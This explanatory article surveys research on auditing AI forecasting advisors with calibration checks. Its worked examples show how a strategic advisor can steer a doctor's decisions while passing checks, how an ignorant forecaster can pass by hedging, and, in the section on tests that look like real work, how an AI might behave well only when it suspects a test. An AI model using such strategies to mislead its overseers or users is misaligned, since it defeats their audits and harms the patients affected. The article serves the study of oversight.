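The expert never has to commit to anything here. The test on past forecasts does the work that commitment does in the persuasion problem.

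An advisor might gain by occasionally failing the test, since a few failures can leave a more favorable mix of outcomes for the periods in which it passes. Jain and Perchet show that this gain is at most proportional to the number of failures, so a large enough penalty for each failure outweighs it. The limit on distortion therefore depends on the decision-maker acting on failures, and it doesn't protect a doctor who keeps following the forecasts after the advisor has failed.

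### Steering the doctor

Among the 4,000 patients in the first example, young men and older women have a 10% risk, young women and older men have a 50% risk, and the doctor treats anyone with a forecast of 40% or more. A 40% threshold makes sense if, for instance, treating a patient who would have had the outcome has a benefit of 0.6 and treating one who wouldn't have had it does a harm of 0.4. The average net benefit of treating a patient with risk p is then p − 0.4.

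An advisor that wants as little treatment as possible says 30% to everyone. An advisor that wants as much as possible starts with the 2,000 high-risk patients and adds x low-risk patients until the average risk has fallen to the threshold:

(1,000 + 0.1x) / (2,000 + x) = 0.4, and so x ≈ 667.

It gives all of these patients a forecast of 40%, and it gives the remaining 1,333 their true risk of 10%.

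| Forecasts | Patients treated | Doctor's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| True risks of 10% and 50% | 2,000 | 200 |
| 30% for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| 40% for all high-risk and a third of low-risk patients, 10% for the rest | 2,667 | 0 |

All three sets of forecasts pass with zero bias at every forecast value. The advisor can lower the share of patients treated from a half to zero or raise it to two thirds. It can't raise the share further because the average risk of the treated patients would fall below 40%, so some forecast of 40% or more would be too high.

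Both distortions eliminate the benefit of the advice to the doctor. In the third row, the doctor treats two thirds of the patients, gaining 0.1 on each of the 2,000 high-risk patients and losing 0.3 on each of the 667 others. The gains and losses cancel out, so the doctor does no better than by treating none.

Decision calibration implies the same limits. It has only two events here, "the forecast recommends treatment" and "the forecast recommends no treatment", and patients in the first must still have an average risk of at least 40%. For this doctor, checking every forecast value separately would add work without further limiting how much the advisor can influence treatment decisions.

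A looser tolerance lets the advisor distort its advice more. If the check allows an expected calibration error of one percentage point, the advisor can say 40% to 2,800 patients whose average risk is about 38.6%. The doctor's total gain then falls to −40, so following the advice is worse than treating nobody. Each further point of tolerance lets the advisor say 40% to another 133 patients. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study how an advisor can best use such a tolerance in general. When the advisor's payoff depends only on the action taken, its best forecasts overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and remain calibrated in the middle.

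The calculations also assume, as Jain and Perchet do, that everyone learns the outcome whatever the doctor does. In a real clinic, treating a patient hides what would have happened without treatment. An advisor that wants less treatment can still be tested, because the patients it calls low-risk go untreated. But an advisor that wants more treatment could forecast 40% for all 4,000 patients. The doctor could not check that forecast, and the limit of two thirds would not hold, unless the doctor left some patients untreated or had comparable records from elsewhere.

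### The same freedom inside each group

Adding men, women, the young and the old to the check turns it into multicalibration on those four groups. The advisor can still get just as many patients treated if it chooses the extra low-risk patients evenly across the groups, taking 333 young men and 333 older women.

| Group | High-risk patients given 40% | Low-risk patients given 40% | True rate among them |
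|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 older men | 333 young men | 40% |
| Women | 1,000 young women | 333 older women | 40% |
| Young | 1,000 young women | 333 young men | 40% |
| Older | 1,000 older men | 333 older women | 40% |

The groups do restrict which patients the advisor can merge. If it took all 667 extra patients from the young men, the true rate among patients with a forecast of 40% would be 34% for men and 50% for women, and both errors would show up in the check.

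In general, forecasts that pass within a group are a contraction of the true probabilities within that group. Conversation calibration works the same way, with the doctor's previous forecast defining the groups. If that forecast was the same for every patient, there is only one group, so the grouping adds no restriction.

When the audit covers the four combinations of age and sex, the advisor can't distort its forecasts and still pass. Every young man has a 10% risk, so any set of young men who receive the same forecast has a true rate of 10%, and any other forecast fails. The same holds for the other three combinations.

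This works because the risk is constant within each cell. If half the young men had a risk of 5% and the other half 15%, depending on whether they smoked, the advisor could again merge the two halves. A finer event helps only if it separates patients whose true risks differ.

### What following the forecasts guarantees

Calibration still gives the doctor some protection, because someone who has only a calibrated forecast to go on can do no better than act on it. Jain and Perchet state this as a long-run no-regret guarantee, meaning that for any forecast value, no other single action would have done better across all the cases that received it.

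Summing over the forecast values shows that following the advice is, on average, at least as good as taking the best fixed action for everyone. For the 4,000 patients, treating nobody yields 0 and treating everybody yields −400, so the doctor is guaranteed at least 0. Both distortions left the doctor with exactly 0, so the guarantee can't be stronger.

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that decision calibration is enough to guarantee that following the forecast gives the best worst-case payoff of any policy based on the forecast alone. The comparison leaves out policies that also use other information the doctor has.

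A doctor might instead skip the check and learn from experience which action has had the best results after each forecast. Jain and Perchet show that this can leave more room for manipulation. In their example, the expert says "low" when the true probability is 20% and "high" when it is 80% for the first half of a long series, then swaps the two words. The decision-maker keeps responding to the old meanings until enough contrary cases build up, and even then adapts to the average over the whole record. The expert's average payoff is about 2.55, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test. A calibration check would detect the swap, because the outcome rate after "low" rises from 20% towards 50%.

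The guarantee also doesn't show which of two advisors is better. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always says 50% and is perfectly calibrated. The other says 0% or 100% on 99% of days, and is right on all of them. On the remaining days it says 49% when the true rate is 51%, or 51% when the true rate is 49%. Only the second has any calibration error, yet nobody would do worse by following it than the first, whatever decision they faced.

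### A doctor who knows better

The comparison with a fixed action leaves out what the doctor could have done using her own knowledge. Suppose she knows from her practice that young women have a 50% risk, but knows only the average risk for everyone else, about 23%. Without an advisor, she would treat the 1,000 young women and gain 100. If she follows an advisor that reports a 30% risk for every patient, she treats nobody and gains nothing.

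The advisor has passed the check, and the guarantee holds, since the decision-maker did no worse than she would have by treating everybody or nobody. But the guarantee doesn't cover "treat young women", because that is neither a fixed action nor a rule based on the forecast, and she is worse off than she would have been without the advisor.

*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes a similar point about people who receive several calibrated forecasts. A decision-maker who considers the forecasts jointly can sometimes do better than the usual benchmark, which is the best rule based on a single expert's reports. The doctor's own estimate is another such source, and she does worse by discarding it.

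An agreement protocol can protect her if she states what she knows. Suppose she replies to the advisor's 30% with 50% for young women and 23% for everyone else. In the next round, the advisor's forecasts must be right on average among the patients for whom she said 50%. Those patients all have a 50% risk, so the advisor has to say 50% for them too. She loses this protection if she repeats the advisor's 30%, so she has to write down her own forecast before she accepts the advisor's.

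### When the check covers only group averages

An advisor can distort its advice far more if the doctor can compare its claims only with known averages. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study this situation in *Friend or Foe*. A designer knows what share of patients in each group needs a treatment and gives the AI another attribute of the patients. The AI reports how need varies with that attribute. The report must match the known averages, and the designer then treats everyone whose reported probability of need is at least one half. The designer earns 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and earns 0 for not treating.

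In the main example, 40% of patients need treatment and 40% have the attribute. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the 400 with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment. An honest AI reports this, the designer treats those 400, and the average payoff is +0.4. A hostile AI instead reports that none of the 400 need treatment and that two thirds of the other 600 do. That is still 400 patients in total, so the report matches the known average of 40%. The designer treats the 600, none of whom need it, and the average payoff is −0.6.

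The designer doesn't know which kind of AI it is dealing with, so the only protection in this model is to choose what the AI gets to see. Fudenberg and Liang work out the best available combinations of best and worst cases. When 40% of patients need treatment, the main options are these:

| Attribute given to the AI | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One that singles out just under 20% of patients | +0.2 | −0.2 |
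| One that singles out 40% of patients | +0.4 | −0.6 |

The 20% threshold follows from the known average. If the attribute identifies fewer than 20% of patients, the AI can get the other 80% or more treated only by claiming that at least half of them need it. That would be more than 40% of the population, which contradicts the average the designer knows, so a lie can affect only the small segment. With a larger segment, the AI can choose which group gets treated, so moving from the second option to the third raises the best case by 0.2 and lowers the worst case by 0.4.

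The right choice depends on how much weight the designer puts on the worst case, which one can read as the probability that the AI is hostile. If that weight is below one third, the designer should take the third option. Between one third and one half, the second option is best, and above one half the AI should get nothing. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, any improvement in the best case makes the worst case worse by the same amount. If 30% of patients need treatment and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10% of patients, the attribute should single out at most 10% of them.

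The proposed remedy is therefore to disclose attributes that isolate rare segments in which the need for treatment may be high, and to pool everyone else. The designer can do better with some idea of how predictive an attribute could be. In that case, the best attributes could prove that a patient needs treatment but never that a patient doesn't need it. If 30% of patients need treatment, the designer then benefits from giving the AI some information as long as the weight on the worst case is below about 71%, instead of 50%.

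Withholding information from an AI limits how far it can distort its advice, but also gives an honest AI less to work with. Auditors can still use the withheld information in their checks, for example by splitting the outcomes by age or sex without showing either to the AI.

Comparing outcomes with forecasts at each forecast value would expose the lie in the main example. None of the 600 patients with a forecast of two thirds needed treatment (a bias of +67 points), while all 400 with a forecast of 0% did (a bias of −100 points). If the forecast of two thirds were right, the chance that five treated patients in a row would turn out not to need treatment would be 1 in 243.

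An AI that had to pass this check could still forecast 40% for everyone, or group the 400 patients in need with 400 others and forecast 50% for all of them. Either way, the designer's payoff is 0 rather than −0.6. But the check requires outcomes, and Fudenberg and Liang model a single decision made before any outcomes are observed, leaving repeated interaction to future work. Their remedy suits a new advisor, or a treatment whose results take years to appear.

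### Moving one person's prediction

The limits so far apply to averages over many cases, and a calibration check puts almost no limit on how far the advisor can distort its advice to a single person. In a set of 2,000 people, moving one forecast from 40% to 60% raises the mean squared error by at most 0.0001. If the mean squared error is 0.2 and the check allows a 1% increase, the allowance is 0.002, which is twenty times as large.

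Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, measured how far someone could exploit this by choosing among models that score about equally well. They used four public data sets: about 10,000 home-equity credit applications, 1,000 German loan applicants, 5,278 defendants from Broward County, Florida (the outcome is rearrest within two years), and 48,842 people from the US census (the outcome is an income above $50,000).

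For each data set, they trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models, varying ordinary choices such as the type of model, its settings and the treatment of missing values. They compared these with a reference model that a good-faith analyst might have picked from a smaller search. Then they counted the people in the test data who got the opposite yes-or-no decision from at least one model whose Brier score (mean squared error) was within a set percentage of the reference model's.

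| Data | Decisions reversible within 1% | Within 1%, with extra metrics | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |
| Rearrest | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Income | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |

The extra metrics measured how well the model ranked people, how evenly it gave favorable decisions to different groups, whether its average forecast matched the average outcome, and whether its forecasts were generally too extreme or too moderate. The last two are aspects of calibration. Adding these metrics reduced the share of reversible decisions in all four data sets, but the share remained substantial in three. With one exception, Chou and colleagues could reverse any individual decision in the validation data by directly changing a finished model, while staying within 1% of the original score.

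A decision counts as reversible if some suitable model reverses it. Different people may need different models, so no single model reverses 48.5% of the German decisions. Some reversals also correct a mistake by the reference model. The researchers chose each model for a particular person, as a company might after a customer has complained. An advisor that uses one forecasting rule for thousands of patients is more constrained, because its distortions have to average out at every forecast value.

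The experiments therefore don't show that AI advisors distort their forecasts. They also don't show how much distortion would pass a check by forecast value within groups, because the study didn't run one. All the models used tabular data, and Chou and colleagues note that language models may behave differently. The results do establish that good aggregate scores are weak evidence about any one person's forecast, particularly if someone chose the model after learning whose case was in dispute.

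Bringing two models into agreement doesn't fully solve this. Chou and colleagues tested Reconcile, an algorithm by Aaron Roth and colleagues that finds cases where two models disagree and uses observed outcomes to correct the one that is further off. When they picked the second model to reverse a person's decision, both models ended up with the reversed decision in 6.5% of home-equity cases and 41.9% of German ones. With a randomly chosen second model, the figures were 1.1% and 19.9%. Part of that difference arises because a random model often agrees with the first model from the start.

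For a one-off analysis, they recommend that analysts register in advance how they will choose a model. For a system in continuous use, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that disputes are settled with the model that made the original decision.

One of the choices such a plan has to specify is recalibration, which means adjusting a finished model's forecasts to fit outcomes in a separate set of cases. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, tested three common recalibration methods on nine credit portfolios. For each portfolio he trained up to 20 models, kept those that ranked applicants nearly as well as the best one, and measured how often their decisions differed from the best model's.

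Overall, recalibration made the models agree more. Among cases in the rarer outcome class, average disagreement fell from 13.8% to between 8.4% and 9.8%, depending on the method. But in two small portfolios whose models were already well calibrated, disagreement and calibration error rose. Each had fewer than 270 cases for fitting the adjustment, and Cavus suspects that the more flexible methods fitted noise. That is plausible but not yet established, since it rests on two portfolios and his account of the effect omits a third of similar size.

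Chou and colleagues report in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that removing a calibration check raised the share of reversible decisions in the German data by 9.5 points, so the check made manipulation harder in their experiment. Cavus also cites the paper as independent support, but says that the check raised the share by that amount.

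## Passing a known list of checks without knowing the truth

The advisors in the previous section knew every patient's risk and revealed less than they knew. An advisor can also pass the same checks without knowing anything about the patients. In a stable population, it only has to forecast the outcome rate so far. It can also pass when the outcomes follow no stable pattern, and even when an opponent picks them to make its forecasts look bad. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the advisor knows anything its user doesn't.

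### Calibration on any sequence

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published this result in 1998, seven years after they first reported it. Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that journals had rejected the paper on the grounds that the result couldn't be true.

The forecaster needs randomness. Suppose an opponent can predict each forecast and makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The event then happens 100% of the time after forecasts below 50% and 0% of the time after all others, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. The opponent can't do this if the forecaster draws each forecast at random and the outcome doesn't depend on the draw.

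Hart's own 1995 proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses each day's weather and remembers all past forecasts. The proof has three steps.

1. Allow the forecaster only N forecasts, at the midpoints of N equal intervals. With N = 10, they are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Fix the number of days, T, so that both players have finitely many strategies.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. She could work out the true probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to her calibration error, and chance variation in the weather adds at most ½√(N/T) on average. With N = 10 and T = 1,000, each is 5 percentage points, so her expected error is at most 10 points.
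3. Apply John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a finite game where players may randomize, if the forecaster has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies, she also has a single strategy that does equally well against all of them. She can therefore keep her expected error to 10 points without knowing how the rainmaker chooses.

The swap in the third step is valid only because the game is finite and the players may randomize. Elsewhere, the same swap can be a fallacy. Hart notes that every child has a mother, but no one woman is the mother of every child. In general, N³ days are enough for an expected error of 1/N, so 8,000 days give an error of 5 percentage points and a million days give 1.

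### Hedging one case at a time

The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists but doesn't describe it. Later constructions give explicit strategies, based on an idea simple enough to follow by hand.

The forecaster sorts her forecasts into ten bins, 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, with 40% itself in the 40–50% bin. For each bin she keeps a running gap, the number of events that happened minus the sum of her forecasts in that bin. Suppose the gap is +2 in the 30–40% bin, where her forecasts have been too low, and −1 in the 40–50% bin, where they have been too high. She now forecasts 39.9% with probability one third and 40% with probability two thirds.

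| Forecast | Probability of choosing it | Gap in its bin before | Gap if the outcome happens | Gap if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.9% | 1/3 | +2 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| 40% | 2/3 | −1 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

The sum of the two squared gaps starts at 5 and rises on average to 5.36 if the outcome happens, or 5.16 if it doesn't. If she had always said 39.9%, an opponent could have raised the sum to 7.77 by making the outcome happen. Choosing randomly between two almost identical numbers prevents most of that increase, because whatever widens one gap narrows the other.

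She can do this whenever two neighboring bins have gaps of opposite sign. If every gap is positive, she says 100%; if every gap is negative, she says 0%; and if a gap is zero, she uses that bin. The expected sum of squared gaps then grows by at most about 1 per case. After 10,000 cases it is at most about 10,000, so the sizes of the ten gaps add up to at most about 316 on average. Dividing by the number of cases gives a calibration error of at most about 3 percentage points, which she achieves using only her own records, without looking at any patients.

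### From one check to almost any test

Ehud Lehrer in 2001, and Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra in 2003, extended the result from cases grouped by forecast value to cases picked out by many other rules. These conditions can be as demanding as calibration on every subsequence that a computer program could select, an example given by Gupta and colleagues. Adding events to the list therefore doesn't by itself prevent an ignorant forecaster from passing.

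Also in 2003, Sandroni proved a theorem that covers far more than calibration. It concerns prequential tests, whose results depend only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. The theorem applies to any such test that ends after a fixed number of cases and passes a fully informed expert with probability at least 95%, whatever process produces the outcomes. An ignorant forecaster has a randomized strategy that passes the test with a probability as close to 95% as she likes, whatever the outcomes. The proof again swaps the order of play to show that, because a forecaster who knows the process can pass by forecasting with it, a single strategy passes against every process.

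Eran Shmaya removed the time limit in 2008. His proof uses a theorem by Donald Martin on infinite games in which each player learns the other's move one step late. In *The determinacy of infinite games with eventual perfect monitoring* (2009), he extended the result to tests that require forecasts each day for any finite number of days ahead. Researchers call all these tests manipulable. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) explains that a strategic expert who knows nothing is likely to pass a manipulable test however much data there is.

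Bayes' rule shows what this does to the evidence. After a pass,

odds that the advisor is informed = earlier odds × P(pass if informed) / P(pass if ignorant).

If both probabilities are about 95%, the ratio is about 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds. A pass is still evidence against an ignorant advisor that doesn't hedge, because that advisor can fail. But an advisor may hedge without any bad intent. A developer may add a correction layer to keep a model's forecasts calibrated, and the corrected forecasts can pass the checks even if the underlying model is useless.

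Whether this is bad news depends on why someone runs the check. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a forecaster who wants to be calibrated should welcome Foster and Vohra's result. But a tester learns nothing from a pass if she wants to find out whether an expert knows something she doesn't. Forecasts that pass can also be far from the truth. If an event happens every other time, a forecast of 50% every time is calibrated but wrong by 50 points in every case. If "odd-numbered cases" is on the list of events, the same forecaster has to learn the alternation to keep passing, which makes her forecasts useful but still doesn't show that she knew anything at the start.

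A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can sometimes get a better calibration score by misreporting them. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster who faces a block of fair coin flips, then a block of outcomes that never happen, then a block of outcomes that always happen. Suppose each block has 100 cases and the coin comes up heads 55 times. Honest forecasts of 50%, 0% and 100% have an expected calibration error of 1.7 points. The forecaster can reduce this to zero by saying 50% for ten of the cases she knows to be impossible, because 55 heads in 110 forecasts is exactly 50%. An auditor comparing advisors by calibration error would therefore prefer an advisor that misled ten people to an honest one.

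Gokul and colleagues prove that if a measure of calibration error for sequential forecasts can separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in large samples, it cannot make honesty exactly optimal. Their measure comes very close to doing so. It ignores errors small enough to be sampling noise and adds a small multiple of the mean squared error, which rewards honesty on each forecast.

### Many groups at once

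The early theorems mostly describe what happens in the limit, but algorithms for online multicalibration can pass calibration checks on a stated list of groups in a finite number of cases. In the setting of Gupta and colleagues, the advisor sees each patient's features, states a forecast and then learns the outcome. An adversary may choose both the patients and the outcomes.

The algorithm tracks a gap for every combination of group and forecast bin. For a young woman, it looks up the gaps for every listed group she belongs to, such as women and the young, and combines them for each bin, giving large gaps exponentially more weight than small ones. If the combined figures for two neighboring bins have opposite signs, it randomizes between two forecasts at the boundary, and it never has to randomize over more than two.

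Write |G| for the number of groups, n for the number of bins and T for the number of cases. For each event (a group and a bin), multiply the absolute bias by the event's share of all cases. With a fine enough grid of forecasts, the expected value of the largest such product is at most about

2√(2 ln(2|G|n) / T).

With ten bins, the formula gives these limits:

| Groups on the list | Limit after 10,000 cases | Limit after 1,000,000 cases |
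|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 8.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 points | 1.2 points |

Going from ten groups to a million less than doubles the limit, because the limit grows with the square root of the logarithm. If no patient belongs to more than d groups, d replaces the total number of groups in that logarithm. These figures hold even for the worst possible sequence. They are weak for small events, as is any limit that isn't divided by the size of the event.

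A stricter measure sums the absolute gaps across all forecast values within a group. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the best achievable total over T cases grows roughly as T^(2/3). The average per case therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many cases. For calibration alone, researchers have recently achieved a very slightly lower exponent. Multicalibration is therefore harder in general than calibration alone, though not when the list has a fixed number of groups defined only by the patient's features.

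One of the paper's hard examples shows a limit on how strict a tolerance can be. The advisor sees the true probability in every case, and the check has three events, in which the forecast is well above the truth, well below it, or close to it. Dishonest forecasts build up bias on the first two events, while honest ones build up chance error on the third, and that error alone is of order T^(2/3). Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, a tolerance loose enough to pass an honest expert here is also loose enough to pass a forecaster who only hedges.

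A speaker can use the same strategy to pass a conversation calibration check, because it knows the round and the other party's last forecast before it chooses its own. The correction routine of Collina and colleagues already works without the patient's features.

### What it takes to tell an expert from a hedger

Every way around these theorems drops one of their assumptions. Olszewski and Sandroni's test drops the assumption that experts are judged only on the forecasts they actually make. It requires the expert to submit a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible history, including those that never occur.

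The tester starts from a countable list of infinite outcome sequences that includes a continuation of every finite history. For the i-th sequence and each whole number k, she finds the shortest opening stretch for which the theory gives a total probability of at most 1/2^(k+i) to all other sequences that share it. She rejects the theory if the real sequence isn't on the list and, for every k, begins with one of the openings she found for that k. If the theory is correct, the probability that this happens for any given k is at most 1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + …, which is 1/2^k. Rejection requires it to happen for every k, so the probability of rejecting a correct theory is zero. But no matter how a forecaster randomizes over theories, there are sequences on which the forecaster is certain to fail.

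Those sequences form a large set in the topological sense, but they aren't necessarily likely. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that the test will probably catch an ignorant expert, and they are "not confidently advocating" its use. For any finite list of processes that might produce the data, an ignorant expert can still pass with a probability close to an informed expert's. A version of the test can reject an expert after finitely many cases, but it isn't guaranteed to. A tester can't replace a human expert's memory with an invented history. With a copy of an AI advisor, she could at least run it on invented histories, though the theorem gives her little idea which ones to try.

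Assumptions about the data can also help expose an ignorant forecaster. Outcomes are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as when patients from a stable population arrive at random. They then behave like flips of one coin with an unknown chance of heads. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) proves that an ignorant forecaster can still pass any finite test of this kind, even if she has to forecast as though the data were exchangeable. With infinitely many cases, there is a test she can't manipulate.

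If the expert must state the rate before the first case and stick to it, a test can easily catch one who doesn't know the rate, because a guess will usually be wrong. But that rule also excludes an honest expert who is unsure of the rate at first and expects to learn it. A test that accepts such experts may also pass someone who is only learning from the test.

Limits on computing power are another possible defense. Lance Fortnow and Vohra published a prequential test in 2009 that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. Computing limits offer no protection when the list has a few thousand groups, because the running time of Gupta and colleagues' algorithm grows only in proportion to the number of groups. They could matter if the list consists of every combination of 40 yes-or-no attributes, because each patient then belongs to 2^40 groups, about a trillion, and the algorithm would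 have to look up the gaps for all of them. Gupta and colleagues note that in the worst case any method's running time must grow as a power of the number of groups, but that doesn't prove that the combinations in a particular clinic are hard to handle.

Testing several experts against each other looks more promising, since knowledge should give one of them an edge in squared error. Olszewski and Sandroni left open whether their results extend to this case, and *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) still lists as an open problem which broad classes of tests can identify the better-informed of two agents. In any such test, the experts must not see each other's forecasts before making their own. Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart show in *Calibeating* (2022) that a forecaster who hears a rival first can guarantee a long-run squared error lower than the rival's by the rival's calibration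 error. If the rival says 60% where the true rate is 50%, the improvement is 0.01, and it requires no knowledge beyond the rival's record. In an agreement protocol, an AI that hears the doctor's forecasts first and corrects them can therefore look better informed than she is.

Instead of using a test, the tester can offer a contract with a payment and a penalty, hoping that only informed experts will accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, show that this can't work if being an expert just means holding certain beliefs. The contract has to appeal to experts whatever they believe, so it will appeal just as much to a charlatan who happens to share an expert's belief.

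The result changes if the expert can learn more after accepting the contract. Under Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract, the expert names the outcome he considers least likely and pays a penalty if it occurs. Their example has two outcomes and two models of the world, and each model gives a different outcome a probability of 75%. The expert can run a pilot study that points to the right model 75% of the time. If he initially finds the models equally plausible, he pays the penalty with probability 1/2 without the study and 3/8 with it.

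If the payment is 45, the penalty 100 and the cost of the study 5, the expert expects 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 and accepts. A charlatan with the same belief expects 45 − 50 = −5 and declines. But a charlatan who is 75% sure of one model would expect a gain of 7.5 and accept. No contract can deter all charlatans regardless of their beliefs, because it would also deter the experts. The approach also requires someone who cares about the penalty, which for an AI advisor would presumably be the company that sells it.

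### Secret and randomly chosen events

An auditor might draw a few events at random from a large pool so that the advisor can't tell which ones will be checked. Olszewski and Sandroni analyze random draws for prequential tests, assuming the advisor knows the odds of the draw but not its result. For any random scheme that never rejects a correct theory, the advisor can choose his theory at random, with odds set so that on each given sequence of outcomes the auditor will probably draw a test he passes. Under one random scheme, whatever odds he uses, the auditor almost surely draws a test that would reject him on many possible sequences. He can still set his odds so that he will probably pass, because the sequence that occurs doesn't depend on which test she draws.

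Selecting calibration checks at random from a known pool mostly shifts work from the auditor to the forecaster. The auditor computes biases on only a handful of events, while the forecaster has to prepare for every event in the pool. She can do this by tracking her bias on each one, and her error grows only slowly with the size of the pool.

Keeping the pool secret helps more, because the algorithm needs to know which groups a patient belongs to before it forecasts. If an event depends on a fact the advisor can't see, the advisor can't look up a gap for that event or hedge against it. But an honest advisor can't adjust for that fact either. Among the 4,000 patients, an AI that sees only age would fail an audit of young men even if it honestly gave its best forecast, 30%.

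The table compares two advisors. The honest one states the true rate given everything it observes. The hedger starts with no information and tracks only the events on the published list.

| The audited event depends on | Honest advisor | Hedger |
|---|---|---|
| Facts on the published list | Passes | Passes |
| A combination of facts that the advisor sees but the list omits | Passes | Can fail |
| A hidden fact that affects the risk | Can fail | Can fail |
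| A coin toss after the forecast | Passes | Passes |

Only secret events drawn from the advisor's own inputs can distinguish hedging from honest ignorance, so an auditor who wants to detect hedging should use those. A failure on a fact hidden from the advisor still shows that the forecasts leave out something relevant, but it is no evidence of dishonesty. An event stays secret only until the advisor or its developer learns the result, and after that it belongs on the published list.

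Another form of secrecy is to withhold outcomes until the advisor has forecast a whole batch of cases. This defeats all the hedging strategies, because they work by correcting past errors. Without feedback, the same forecasts would have to pass whether every patient in the batch has the outcome or none does. An agreement protocol in its usual form lacks this protection, because both parties learn the outcome after every case. Batching also fails to catch an advisor that already knows the average outcome rates on the listed events from earlier patients.

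### Tests that look like real work

An advisor may also behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a principal who can't punish an AI or restrict what it does, but can test it in simulation and keep it from remembering earlier tasks. The AI then can't tell whether a task is real. The tests screen out a misaligned AI if it misbehaves during one. They can also discipline a misaligned AI, making it behave well on real tasks because each might be a test.

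With enough tests, the principal can make either effect as strong as she likes. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models such simulations as games and explains why screening works so fast. An AI that misbehaves at random in a fifth of its tasks has an 11% chance (0.8^10) of getting through ten independent tests unnoticed, and a 1% chance of getting through twenty. Chen and colleagues find that screening still works if the principal can't commit to a testing plan, or if the AI sees some clues about whether a task is real.

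The natural way to test a forecasting advisor is to use old cases whose outcomes the auditor already knows. A clinic could mix records of past untreated patients into the cases the advisor sees each day. This would hide the check and also test forecasts high enough to trigger treatment, which otherwise go unchecked. The test works only if the advisor can't spot the old records, and *Trilemma* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes treat the situation, people or data in an evaluation as constructed.

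### A published check that holds for every strategy

Regulators often can't keep their standards secret, because the companies they judge need to know them. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) ask when a published metric still limits real harm even when the audited company does everything it can to improve its score. They study recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. British and European regulators increasingly judge these systems by measured exposure to harmful content.

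Burnat and Davidson examine a weakness that arises because one piece of content has many equivalent versions. An automated detector may score the same hateful statement differently depending on whether it uses the verb "hate", "despise" or "detest". A platform can show the version with the lowest score and improve its rating without reducing the harm. Burnat and Davidson propose publishing classes of equivalent versions and giving every version the highest score in its class, so that a platform gains nothing by switching versions. They prove that this is the smallest correction that gives a whole class one score and never lowers the score of any version.

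The corrected metric comes with a guarantee for every strategy the platform might choose:

harmful share of exposure ≤ (average score) / (lowest corrected score of any harmful class) + (allowance for labeling errors).

In one of their examples, every harmful class has a corrected score of at least 0.85, and the platform's average score may not exceed 0.20. Without labeling errors, at most 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5%, of what the platform shows can be harmful. Under the original scores, one harmful version scored only 0.10, so the same calculation gives 200%, which places no limit on harmful content.

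The allowance for labeling errors has to hold for each version separately, not just on average, because the platform could concentrate on the versions that the labelers got wrong. Long chains of near-equivalent versions can cause such errors, since each version may plausibly match the next even though the first and last no longer mean the same thing.

Passing a calibration check likewise limits the measured bias on the listed events, whatever the advisor's strategy. Scoring the worst version would also apply to an advisor whose forecast changes with the wording of a patient's record, since someone who controls the wording could choose among the forecasts. Burnat and Davidson's guarantee covers only versions within the published classes, not newly invented ones, and it doesn't cover disputes over the protocol or sampling error. They tested it on synthetic catalogs, not on a working platform.

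## Choosing the events to check in advance

An auditor with a few thousand records can check only a limited number of events, and the choice of events determines which biases the audit can find. In the example of the 4,000 patients, the advisor predicts a 30% risk for everyone, but the risk is 10% for young men and older women and 50% for older men and young women. A sensible-looking check of men, women, the young and the old misses this 20-point error, which is present in all four combinations of age and sex. An auditor could instead choose events by starting from the decision, combinations of attributes, a class of rules, what the doctor knows, or the harm an error would do.

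### Events from the decision

A doctor who treats only when the forecast is 40% or more makes the same decision at 12% as at 17%. Decision calibration doesn't distinguish between those two forecasts, because it has only one event per action. For this doctor, the events are "forecast of 40% or more" and "forecast below 40%".

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced the condition and showed that it gives two guarantees. The doctor can work out in advance how well she will do on average by following the forecasts. She also couldn't do better by acting on them as someone who weighs the outcomes differently would, provided the check covers that person's weighting too. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, proved a related result. Across all the cases where the forecasts recommended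 a given action, no other single action would have done better.

1. Take all the cases in which the forecasts recommended not treating.
2. The forecasts are right on average there, so the doctor's estimates of what each action would bring, including treatment, are also right on average.
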